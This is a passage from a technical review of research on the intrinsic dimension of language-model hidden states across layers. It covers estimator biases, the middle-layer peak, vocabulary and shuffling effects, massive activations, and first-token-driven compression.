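Many researchers therefore treat the estimates as lower bounds and rely only on comparisons between layers. If the bias always preserved the order of the layers, a layer with a higher estimate would also have a higher dimension.

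### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the comparisons fail. Their argument relies on the Lipschitz property. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant $L$, the distance between any two outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Linear maps and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, as are the addition of a block's output to the residual stream and, in practice, normalisation. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz.

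Take a small ball of radius $r$ around an input $x$, and let $y$ be the output for $x$. The layer sends every point in that ball to somewhere within $Lr$ of $y$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around $y$ therefore contains at least as much probability as the original ball. Writing $Q$ for probability among the outputs, taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(Lr)$, which is negative for small radii and so reverses the inequality, we get

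$$\frac{\log Q(y, Lr)}{\log (Lr)} \;\le\; \frac{\log P(x,r)}{\log r + \log L}.$$

As $r$ shrinks, $\log r$ goes to minus infinity while $\log L$ stays fixed, so the stretching factor has no effect in the limit. The dimension at $y$ therefore cannot exceed the dimension at $x$, though it can be lower, as when a layer flattens a square onto a line.

Levina and Bickel's test on images of an artificial face illustrates the rule. Only the lighting, horizontal angle and vertical angle change between images. If the pixels vary smoothly with these three settings, the intrinsic dimension is at most three, yet the maximum-likelihood estimate was 4.3. Levina and Bickel thought about 4 was reasonable because several basic views are needed to represent the different poses. But that reasoning counts the linear directions needed to represent the images, which is closer to effective rank than to intrinsic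 dimension.

Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs, because the attention weights can change more abruptly as the vectors get longer. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the result to such sets. This restriction seems minor, because the pointwise dimension depends only on tiny neighbourhoods, so the layer only needs to be Lipschitz near each point. The same reasoning covers most of another exception on their list, routers that select the top few options, such as the one in gpt-oss-120b. The router's output can jump where its selection changes, but everywhere else all inputs in a small enough neighbourhood go to the same networks, and the proof works as before.

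Schulte and Rügamer applied GRIDE to the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and its dimension estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. TwoNN's estimates also rose in image networks, even when they analysed each class of image separately. If the true dimension can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, a constant bias cannot explain these rises, and the estimates do not preserve the order of the layers by true dimension.

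This argument has a gap for last-token states. Because attention brings in information from the preceding tokens, the theorem limits only the dimension of all the token states taken together, and the dimension of the last one alone could still rise. Suppose every prompt ends in "the". Before the first attention block, all the last-token states are the same point (apart from any position information), so their dimension is zero. After it, each state also depends on the preceding words. If those words' states could vary continuously over a five-dimensional set, the last-token states could have up to five dimensions without violating the theorem.

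Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument that closes this gap. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many finite prompts, and a fixed model maps them to at most countably many states. Each state that can occur has a probability $c > 0$, so any ball around it has probability at least $c$, however small the radius. The definition divides the logarithm of the ball's probability, which is at least $\log c$, by a number that goes to minus infinity as the radius shrinks, so the dimension is zero. This holds for every prompt at every layer, so the argument rules out any change in dimension across layers, not just a rise.

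### What a finite distance can show

The second argument would apply equally to any data stored with finite precision, including the simulated balls used to test the estimators. Schulte and Rügamer reply that a digital image approximates something continuous, whereas nothing continuous lies between two words. This difference is real, but it concerns distances far smaller than those between neighbours in a sample. The points of a fine square grid also have dimension zero, but for most purposes we would call the grid two-dimensional, because doubling the radius of a circle much larger than the grid spacing takes in about four times as many points.

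The Lipschitz argument also depends on taking the limit $r \to 0$. If 1,000 points are scattered over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001, neighbours are about 0.001 apart along the strip, ten times its width, so TwoNN gives about 1. A linear layer that stretches the width 10,000-fold turns the strip into a square, and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 before and after, and the layer is Lipschitz with $L = 10{,}000$. In the limit, $\log L$ is negligible compared with $\log r$, but at the distance between neighbours it is larger in magnitude. The estimate rises because the layer has made the variation across the strip, which was too small to matter at that scale, as large as the variation along it.

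Facco and colleagues designed TwoNN to estimate the number of directions in which data vary appreciably. Each atom in a flexible molecule can move at least slightly in three directions, so with unlimited data the dimension would be three times the number of atoms. They call that value "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes" and want to count only the directions in which the molecule can move appreciably. For a short RNA molecule in water, they estimated about nine.

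Schulte and Rügamer have shown that the estimates are not pointwise dimensions, so a rise across layers can't be interpreted as new dimensions in the strict sense. They neither show nor claim that the estimates are meaningless. They suggest that future estimates should at least never increase across Lipschitz layers. That is a fair test for an estimator of the limit that defines pointwise dimension, but a good estimator of dimension at a stated scale ought to fail it on the strip.

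In the early layers, the states become longer and the distances between neighbours grow with them. The mean cosine similarity between states stays nearly flat, and the number of coordinates is constant throughout each language model. Growth alone can't explain a higher estimate, because doubling every vector doubles both $r_1$ and $r_2$ and leaves their ratio unchanged. For the estimate to rise, the two distances have to grow by similar amounts rather than by the same factor. If two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.41, and both distances grow by 10, the ratio falls from 1.41 to 1.037, and an estimate based on it rises from 2 to about 19. Independent variation in many new directions would have a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

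Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the spectrum from centred states and squared singular values, and found that it rises and falls across the layers much as the GRIDE estimates do. The same match appears in several image networks. They propose that the estimates reflect how widely variance is spread over linear directions. This may well be true of these networks, but it is not a general law, because a coiled curve can have high entropy and still be one-dimensional. The two measures were also plotted on separate axes and match only in how they change across layers, so one cannot replace the other.

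### One word or many

An estimate that depends on scale also depends on which points are neighbours at that scale. In text, neighbouring points often represent the same word in different contexts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested how much this matters. They built eleven data sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, cut each passage off at a noun, and measured the model's state at that noun. One data set used a single noun 10,000 times, another used 10,000 different nouns once each, and the rest lay in between.

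Let $N$ be the number of passages, $n$ the number of distinct nouns and $k$ the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, the nearer being number $k/2$. Each noun has $N/n$ samples. At $k=128$, GRIDE compares the 64th neighbour with the 128th. If each noun has 400 samples, both neighbours can be the same noun, and the estimate describes how that noun's state varies with context. With 100 samples per noun, the 128th neighbour must be a different noun. With 40 samples, both must be, and the estimate describes how different nouns lie relative to one another. The change begins where a noun's samples just run out, at

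$$n = \frac{N}{k},$$

which is about 78 nouns for $k=128$ and 625 for $k=16$.

This formula has no adjustable constants, and Osman and colleagues observed the change where it predicts in Qwen3-8B for all six values of $k$ from 16 to 512. The change also appeared in seven other models, with the Levina–Bickel estimator and with a mixture of word types. The formula assumes that samples of one word lie closer to each other than to other words, which is almost always true in early and middle layers. By the final layers, the share of neighbours that are the same word falls to 0.2–0.4 in the most varied data sets, still far above chance.

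The effect of vocabulary size depends on whether neighbours are the same noun or different nouns. When they are the same noun, data sets with fewer nouns give higher estimates. Osman and colleagues conjecture that this is because more samples of each noun reveal more of the ways its state varies, which is also consistent with the downward bias of sparse samples. Estimates instead rise with the number of nouns when neighbours are different nouns, but this effect levels off, and at $k=512$ the curves for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns are almost the same.

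A comparison of nouns with prepositions shows how misleading this can be. With 10,000 samples of each class, the natural variety of words, and $k=128$, nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer. But the samples covered more than 2,600 nouns, with about four samples each on average, and only about 43 prepositions, with more than 200 each. The noun estimate therefore came mostly from comparing different nouns, and the preposition estimate mostly from comparing uses of the same preposition. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

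With 400 samples per word and $k=128$, both estimates in the reversed result describe variation within a word. The result therefore suggests that a preposition's state varies with context in more ways than a noun's does, but it doesn't show how different prepositions are arranged compared with different nouns. That comparison would need fewer samples per word or a larger $k$. Estimates from ordinary collections of prompts mix variation within words and between words, because a common final word may have hundreds of samples and a rare one only one.

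The layer where an estimate peaks appears to be less fragile than the estimate's value. Osman and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers on both sides of the change. Data sets right at the change also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, where same-word neighbours become scarcer. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to the switch from one kind of neighbour to the other.

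## How does dimensionality change from the first layer to the last?

On ordinary text, the estimated intrinsic dimension of hidden states usually rises through the early layers, peaks in the first two thirds of the network, and then falls. But in some of the same models, matrix-based entropy drops almost to zero in the middle layers.

### The hump

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that dimensionality rises and then falls across the layers of convolutional networks that classify images. Researchers now call this pattern the "hunchback". According to Mabrok's *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), in 2023 Valeriani and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers for images and proteins. They also did a preliminary analysis of one language model, on a single dataset.

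Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension in five language models with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates each: OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixed corpus called the Pile, and built each across-prompt matrix from the last-token states of 10,000 sequences. For each model and corpus, they chose a scale at which the GRIDE estimate was stable, often comparing the 32nd neighbour with the 64th. The estimates are in the tens and rise to a main peak in the middle layers. In four of the models this peak starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models have another peak near the last layer, but it is as high as the main one only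 in OLMo.

The hump also appears in very different samples. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, used all of the same models except OLMo and built a within-prompt matrix from the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 documents. Their GRIDE estimate, which compared the 2nd neighbour with the 4th, again peaked in the early to middle layers. Mabrok pooled tokens from many Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer, in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimates peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers, a profile Mabrok calls an hourglass even though it is widest in the middle.

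The hump is less clear in the residual stream when the prompts are multiple-choice questions. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave such questions to 28 models and recorded the MLP block's output and the residual stream after that output was added, both at the last token in each layer. The MLP outputs have a clear hump, but the dimension of the stream changes more smoothly and more often only rises or only falls. This is possible because a block's output can vary in many ways from prompt to prompt even when adding it changes the stream little.

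### A peak and a valley in the same layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the entropy of the within-prompt matrix falls to 0.02 bits in LLaMA3 8B, and Skean and colleagues also report that entropy dips in the middle layers. This seems to conflict with the finding that dimension peaks where entropy is close to zero.

Neither the choice of matrix nor the choice of measure fully explains why some results show a peak and others a valley. Cheng and colleagues use the last tokens of many prompts, while the valley comes from all the tokens of one prompt, including the first, whose vector can be enormous. Viswanathan and colleagues also use all the tokens of one prompt, including the first, but still find a peak. As for the measure, Schulte and Rügamer's entropies, which they computed from last tokens across prompts, rise and fall much like their GRIDE estimates.

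| | Last tokens of many prompts | All tokens of one prompt, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to near neighbours | Peak (Cheng and colleagues) | Peak (Viswanathan and colleagues) |
| Entropy of squared singular values | Rise and fall (Schulte and Rügamer) | Valley (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) |

The valley therefore seems to appear only when the matrix contains a very long vector and the measure weights vectors by their squared length. For example, if the first token's vector in a 1,024-token prompt is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, and the other 1,023 are spread equally over 1,023 directions, the entropy is 0.02 bits. Without the first token, it would be 10 bits. The first token barely changes a nearest-neighbour estimate.

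The two entropy studies also differ in centring, but centring changes little when one long row dominates the matrix, so it probably doesn't explain the valley. The comparison is still indirect because the four studies used different texts and prompt lengths. But a difference between models is an unlikely explanation, since Llama 3 8B or its close relative Llama 3.1 8B appears in all four cells.

### Dips in nearest-neighbour estimates

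First-token vectors with large norms don't explain every middle-layer dip in dimension. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a dip with the Levina–Bickel estimator in data that excluded the prompt's first token. They used the states from which the model produces each new token while it writes out answers to grade-school maths problems.

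Zhang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3, and Osman and colleagues found a middle-layer peak in Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia passages, so the difference between their results is more likely due to the text than the model. Successive steps of one solution deal with the same problem, so their states may be close neighbours, whereas Osman and colleagues' passages were mostly unrelated. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues don't report which states were neighbours.

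A narrow task can also produce a dip in the dimension of last-token states taken from separate prompts. Joshi and colleagues gave Pythia models questions such as "What is 37 plus 12?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. Each arithmetic operation had only 5,000 possible questions, which differed only in their two numbers. In the larger models, the accuracy measured from each layer's state began to rise just after the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point. The middle-layer peak, though common on varied text, is therefore not a fixed property of a model.

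### Why shuffling lowers one peak and raises another

Cheng and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of each whole corpus before cutting it into sequences, and the estimated dimension stayed low in every layer. Viswanathan and colleagues cut each document into blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 tokens and shuffled the blocks. Smaller blocks produced a higher peak in estimated dimension.

The two experiments use different matrices, neighbourhood sizes and shuffling methods. To compare them, Viswanathan and colleagues took a 20-token passage from each of their 2,244 documents, shuffled the tokens within it, and measured the last-token states across passages in Llama 3 8B. This time the original order had the more prominent peak. The model and documents were the same as before, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the matrix compares prompts or the tokens of one prompt.

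It is less certain why shuffling raises the dimension of a document's tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the tokens of a coherent document share meaning, which lowers their dimension, and that shuffling destroys it. But when last tokens are compared across prompts, shuffled text has the lower dimension, and they attribute this to a lack of shared meaning too. A lack of shared meaning can't explain both effects without a further assumption.

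A more plausible explanation is that shuffling changes how the rows can differ. The last token's state can reflect the topic, grammar and argument of the text before it, and 10,000 coherent sequences differ in all of these. Random words have no argument and little grammar, so their last states have fewer ways to differ. Within one document, the topic is the same for every token and adds no variation. Coherent documents also repeat words in similar contexts, so some of their states may be nearly identical. Shuffling gives each repetition a different context, which makes those states less similar. If this is right, the increase within prompts should come mainly from words that occur more than once, which would be easy to check.

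Viswanathan and colleagues also kept the word order of Wikipedia texts but replaced 10% to 100% of the words with random ones. The average dimension in Llama 3 8B rose with the share of replaced words. The increase was visible at 10% and levelled off at around 40 to 60%. They take this as evidence that the dimension depends on local coherence. But random replacements also make the vocabulary more varied, and Osman and colleagues' results show that vocabulary variety alone can change the estimated dimension.

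### Dimension and prediction error

The sign also flips when researchers compare dimension with surprisal, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the actual next tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each one. Lower surprisal means better predictions.

Cheng and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and corpus. Surprisal tended to be lower when the peak in dimensionality was higher (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09) and when it started at an earlier layer (0.65, p = 0.01). The evidence for the second correlation is weaker than its p-value implies, because the 15 points come from only five models, each model's peak starts at nearly the same layer in all three corpora, and OPT's starts much later than the rest.

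Viswanathan and colleagues compared 2,244 documents within one model at a time. Documents with a *higher* dimension had higher surprisal, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in OPT-6.7B. This is compatible with the result across models, because a better model may spread different prompts over more dimensions even though, within any one model, less predictable documents have more varied token states.

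Their explanation begins at the output. The map from the last hidden state to the next-token scores is linear, and in Llama 3 8B the dimension of the last layer correlates almost perfectly (0.98, on a log scale) with that of the scores. The dimension of the scores in turn has a correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions, and the average entropy is close to the average surprisal. To show why more dimensions might mean more entropy, Viswanathan and colleagues consider a toy model in which the probabilities of $D$ possible tokens are drawn uniformly from all distributions over them. The expected entropy is

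$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{D} \;\approx\; \ln D - 0.42 ,$$

or 1.9 nats for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100.

However, this only shows that a choice among more tokens tends to be more uncertain. The softmax function doesn't tie entropy to intrinsic dimension in general. For example, doubling every score makes the predictions more confident but leaves the estimated dimension unchanged. The correlation must therefore come from how trained models respond to text. It also doesn't hold at every layer of Llama 3 8B. When Viswanathan and colleagues used trained linear maps to turn intermediate states into next-token predictions, the correlation between dimension and the entropy of those predictions was about −0.5 around layer 20.

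### What the peak has been taken to mean

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as an abstraction phase, in which the states first represent the grammar and meaning of the input as a whole. Much of their evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on each layer's states. Through the peak, probes get worse at identifying how long a sentence is and which words it contains. Probes that detect swapped neighbouring words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a word that doesn't belong in the sentence reach or approach their maximum accuracy within the peak. In OPT, both the peak and this maximum come late. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments levels off at the peak.

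They also measured how far two layers agree on which inputs are close together. For each of $N$ inputs, they found its nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank $r_i^B$ by distance in layer $B$. The information imbalance is twice the average rank divided by $N$,

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{B} ,$$

which is about 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same and about 1 if they are unrelated. From the peak layers to the first layer it is high, so inputs that are neighbours at the peak usually weren't neighbours at the start. Between the peak layers of different models it is low. The models had arrived at similar neighbourhoods, even though they came from different developers.

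Attention adds information from the other words to the last token's state, which should give the state more ways to vary. This mixing may be necessary for the peak in dimensionality, but it is not enough without training and coherent text. Cheng and colleagues found no comparable peak in shuffled text and none at all in untrained models, even though attention mixes tokens in both. In Pythia, the peak grew as training went on.

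These controls show that the peak depends on something the model has learned, though that may not be abstraction. After the peak, the dimension falls while probes for grammar and meaning still perform near their best, so the states can keep this information without a high dimension.

Zhang and colleagues treat a low dimension as a sign of abstraction. They tested patterns such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share despite having no words in common. Probes trained on one vocabulary and tested on the other did best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to recover. They link this result to the dip in dimension, although they measured the dip on maths solutions, not on these patterns.

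Both papers find that the middle layers represent less about individual words and more about the relations between them, but the dimension peaks there in one paper and dips there in the other. A peak or a dip alone is therefore not enough to identify abstraction. Valeriani and colleagues had also found the crucial semantic information in a low-dimensional phase, between two peaks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this result may be partly due to the study's averaging of each sequence's tokens and its use of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

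Joshi and colleagues link the peak to the point where the model reaches an answer. To find that point, they applied the final normalisation and output map directly to each layer's state and checked whether the correct answer had the highest score. On science and maths questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in the MLP outputs. They saw the hump only where accuracy rose well above the baseline. They describe the link as correlational, and none of these studies tested whether changing a layer's dimension changes the answers.

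### Does the peak grow with the model's width?

If hidden states used a fixed share of the available space, the peak dimension would double with the number of coordinates. It does nothing of the kind. Mabrok's six models form three pairs:

| Models | Coordinates | TwoNN peak | Levina–Bickel peak | Levina–Bickel, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2 XL | 768, 1,600 | 19.2, 20.2 | 23.1, 27.0 | 11.2, 14.7 |
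| OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B | 768, 2,048 | 19.5, 20.9 | 25.0, 29.1 | 15.4, 14.2 |
| Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B | 768, 2,048 | 21.7, 22.1 | 27.0, 29.8 | 17.4, 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks rise by 2 to 7%, which is close to the sampling error, because each estimate from 1,800 states has a standard error of at least 2.4%. The Levina–Bickel peaks rise by 10 to 17%. Both estimators underestimate high dimensions the most, so the true growth could be larger than the growth in the table.

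Cheng and colleagues, with 10,000 states per matrix, did find that the peak rises from Pythia-2.8B to Pythia-6.9B and then only slightly to Pythia-12B, as the number of coordinates goes from 2,560 to 4,096 and 5,120. An earlier study of OPT models by some of the same researchers found no significant change between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates, as Guda (2026) notes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*.

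Guda used the participation ratio instead, in 18 models with 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates. For each prompt, Guda removed the direction of the predicted token from the last token's state, then removed the strongest principal components across prompts in two steps. On short-answer prompts, the remainder had a participation ratio of 33 to 65 in the ten models tuned to follow instructions. The two widest models, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, had ratios of 36 and 42.5, while gpt-oss-120b, which is tied for the narrowest, had the highest, 64.7.

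Guda concludes that extra width adds room but no effective dimensions, but could hardly have found many more with prompts this similar. The 224 prompts were 14 questions, each worded 16 ways by combining four two-way choices. On 96 open-ended prompts, the participation ratio of the first set of components that Guda removed averaged 13.6, compared with about 4 on the short-answer prompts. The input clearly affects the result, and a wider model may need more varied input before it uses more dimensions. Across all these studies, dimension grows far more slowly than width, if at all.

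### The last layer

In Mabrok's models, the Levina–Bickel estimate of dimension at the last layer is 47 to 64% of its peak. The architecture may explain the drop. Later layers use a middle-layer state to compute the next token, and attention at later positions uses it too. The last layer's state is used only to produce the scores for the next token, so training doesn't favor preserving differences between states that don't affect those scores.

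This doesn't always mean a steady decline, since Cheng and colleagues found late peaks in their models. Their probes for individual words also improve again after the main peak, probably because the model is about to output a word. In Guda's short-answer prompts, the direction of the predicted token is on average 84° from the main directions of variation, shrinking to about 73° at the last layer. The state is turning towards the output, but most of the variation between prompts still lies in other directions.

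The task affects dimension more in the final layers than in the middle layers, because it determines how many different outputs the model needs. A multiple-choice question, for example, has only a few possible answers. When Joshi and colleagues added more worked examples to the prompt, the dimension of the last MLP output fell, which is consistent with the model concentrating on the answer letters. However, a low final dimension is a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two varied widely across datasets and disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

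A change at the last layer can also come from the measurement. Some software may store the last state after the final normalisation but all earlier states before it. The normalised vectors have nearly equal length, so any measure that depends on length can jump at the last layer even if the layer itself does nothing unusual.

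## How can one token make a whole layer look one-dimensional?

In the middle layers of many language models, the first token's vector is hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others, and nearly all of that length comes from two or three coordinates. Because the top share depends on squared lengths, those coordinates can bring the share close to 1 for the whole within-prompt matrix.

### Massive activations

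*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values. It counts a coordinate as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a middle layer holds about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. The largest is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. The square of the largest value is 6.9 million, while the squares of all 4,096 coordinates of an ordinary token add up to perhaps several hundred.

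In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations always appear in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has them, and in Mixtral-8x7B words such as "and" and "of" can have them too. Their position can also depend on whether the prompt opens with the beginning-of-sequence token that many models expect. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has massive activations on the first full stop if this token is missing, and on the token itself if it is present. Researchers who drop the first row of a matrix to remove the dominant direction may therefore drop the wrong row.

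### How an MLP block produces them

Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge at layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the blocks in between typically add values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The massive values remain in the residual stream until one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

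In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the jump happens. The normalisation before the MLP block multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so a token gets a longer normalised copy if its values are concentrated in coordinates with large factors. This makes the first token's copy much longer than the others at layer 7, but not in earlier layers. The MLP block then amplifies the difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that the MLP weights generate the massive activations and the normalisation before them regulates their size.

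Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the arithmetic of the amplification in LLaMA2-7B. Its MLP blocks compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the normalised copy, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For tokens that acquire massive activations, SiLU changes its input very little, so the block multiplies two linear functions of $h$. Each output coordinate $k$ is then approximately a quadratic form $h^\top S_k h$. In the coordinates that become massive, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the rest, which leaves

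$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta ,$$

where $s$ is the eigenvector, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, and $\sqrt d$ is the length of $h$.

For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ is about $1/d$, so this term is about $\lambda_k$. For a vector pointing exactly along $s$, it is $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as large in LLaMA2-7B. Few tokens align closely enough with $s$ to make the term large. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together, in ratios fixed by their eigenvalues. The four massive values in LLaMA2-7B fit this account, since 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7.

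The token responsible is usually the first one. Qwen3-4B has no special opening token, so the first token is an ordinary word that varies between prompts. But Shi and colleagues found that after layer 7, its state points in almost the same direction whatever the prompt. These first words share only their position. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas every later token can also attend to the tokens before it, and this difference probably allows the early layers to turn the state of any first word towards $s$.

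Some models have more than one such layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two MLP blocks that introduce massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and one token's vector ends up much longer than the others because the others shrink.

### From one long row to one large singular value

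Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long first row must produce a dominant direction. Let $M=\|x_0\|^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R=\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2$ the total squared length of the other tokens' vectors, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The fraction of the other tokens' squared magnitude that lies along the first token's direction is

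$$\alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The theorem states that

$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\; M+\alpha R .$$

The proof takes one step. The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, so any particular $v$ gives a lower bound. Choose $v=x_0/\|x_0\|$. Then $\|Xv\|^2$ is the sum of the squared projections of the rows onto the first token's direction. The first row contributes $M$, and every other row contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, which adds up to $\alpha R$. Dividing by the total squared magnitude gives a bound on the top share:

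$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\;\ge\;\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

Suppose the first token has length 100, and 100 other tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to one another. Then $M=10{,}000$, $R=100$ and $\alpha=0$. The top share is 10,000/10,100, or 0.990. The effective rank from squared singular values is

$$\exp\bigl(-0.9901\ln 0.9901+0.0099\ln 10{,}100\bigr)\approx 1.11 .$$

Without the first token it is 100. (The version from unsquared singular values gives 20 with the first token and 100 without it.)

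If we replace the 100 perpendicular vectors with 100 copies of one of them, the other tokens use one direction instead of 100. Yet the top share is still 0.990, and the effective rank from squares falls only from 1.11 to 1.06. The theorem therefore doesn't show that content tokens (those without massive activations) are compressed, because it would hold even if they used every available dimension.

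The alignment term $\alpha$ matters little once $M$ is large. If all 100 content tokens were at 60° to the first token, $\alpha$ would be 0.25, and the lower bound on the top share would rise only from 0.990 to 0.993. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$ throughout the compressed layers.

The theorem covers a single massive row, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that $n$ massive rows could span up to $n$ directions. But massive activations keep nearly fixed ratios between coordinates, so rows containing them should be nearly parallel, as the four values from LLaMA2-7B suggest. Two massive rows may therefore strengthen the same dominant direction instead of creating a second one.

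### Layer profiles and ablations

To test whether real models behave this way, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured three quantities across the layers of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters: the entropy of the within-prompt matrix, the length of the first token's vector, and the amount of attention that token receives. The vector's length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy drops at the same point. Across models, the changes in length and entropy from one layer to the next have an average correlation of −0.9. The bounds are nearly exact in the compressed layers of Pythia 410M and loose in its first layers, before the jump. The three quantities vary across layers in much the same way for code, web text and competition maths as for grade-school maths, and in Pythia the pattern is in place after about 1,000 of 143,000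 training steps.

Near the end of the network, the ratio of the first token's vector length to that of the other tokens falls from above 1,000 to below 10. At a ratio of 10, the first token of a 200-token prompt would hold only a third of the squared magnitude if the other vectors all had the same length as each other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute most of this fall to growth in the other vectors, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues emphasise the late blocks that cancel the massive values. Both changes lower $M/R$.

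A correlation across layers could have some other cause, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened. At the layers where massive activations arise, they left out the MLP block's output for the first token and kept everything else:

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} \leftarrow x_0^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_0).$$

In LLaMA3 8B, doing this at the first layer alone keeps the first token's vector no more than twice as long as the others, and the entropy stays at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, removing one stage reduces the compression, and removing all of them eliminates it.

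The size of the recovery is unclear because the unit of these entropies is ambiguous. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, the intervention has undone much of the compression. If it is in bits, as the text and captions state, the top share is still at least 0.89. In that case, the content tokens would have to share a direction of their own, because a first token at most twice as long as each of the other 99 can hold no more than about 4% of the squared magnitude.

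### Constant, but needed

The dominant direction in these layers carries very little information about the prompt. Over 100 long texts, the larger massive activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of the mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these nearly constant values do by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model as normal. The table below reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty as the model's predictions.

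| Massive activations | LLaMA2-13B perplexity on Wikipedia text | LLaMA2-13B mean accuracy on five benchmarks | LLaMA2-7B mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect. So these models depend on the massive values being present, but not on them varying with the input.

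Normalisation is one reason massive values have so much influence. In LLaMA2-13B, each token's vector has 5,120 coordinates, and the two massive values average −1,277.5 and −787.8. Before the learned factors are applied, normalisation reduces these to about −61 and −38, and shrinks a coordinate of 0.4 to 0.02. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the first word was, with two large entries and almost nothing else. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this vector as working like an extra parameter of the model. If we set the two values to zero, normalisation enlarges the remaining coordinates, and the block receives a quite different vector.

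### Attention sinks

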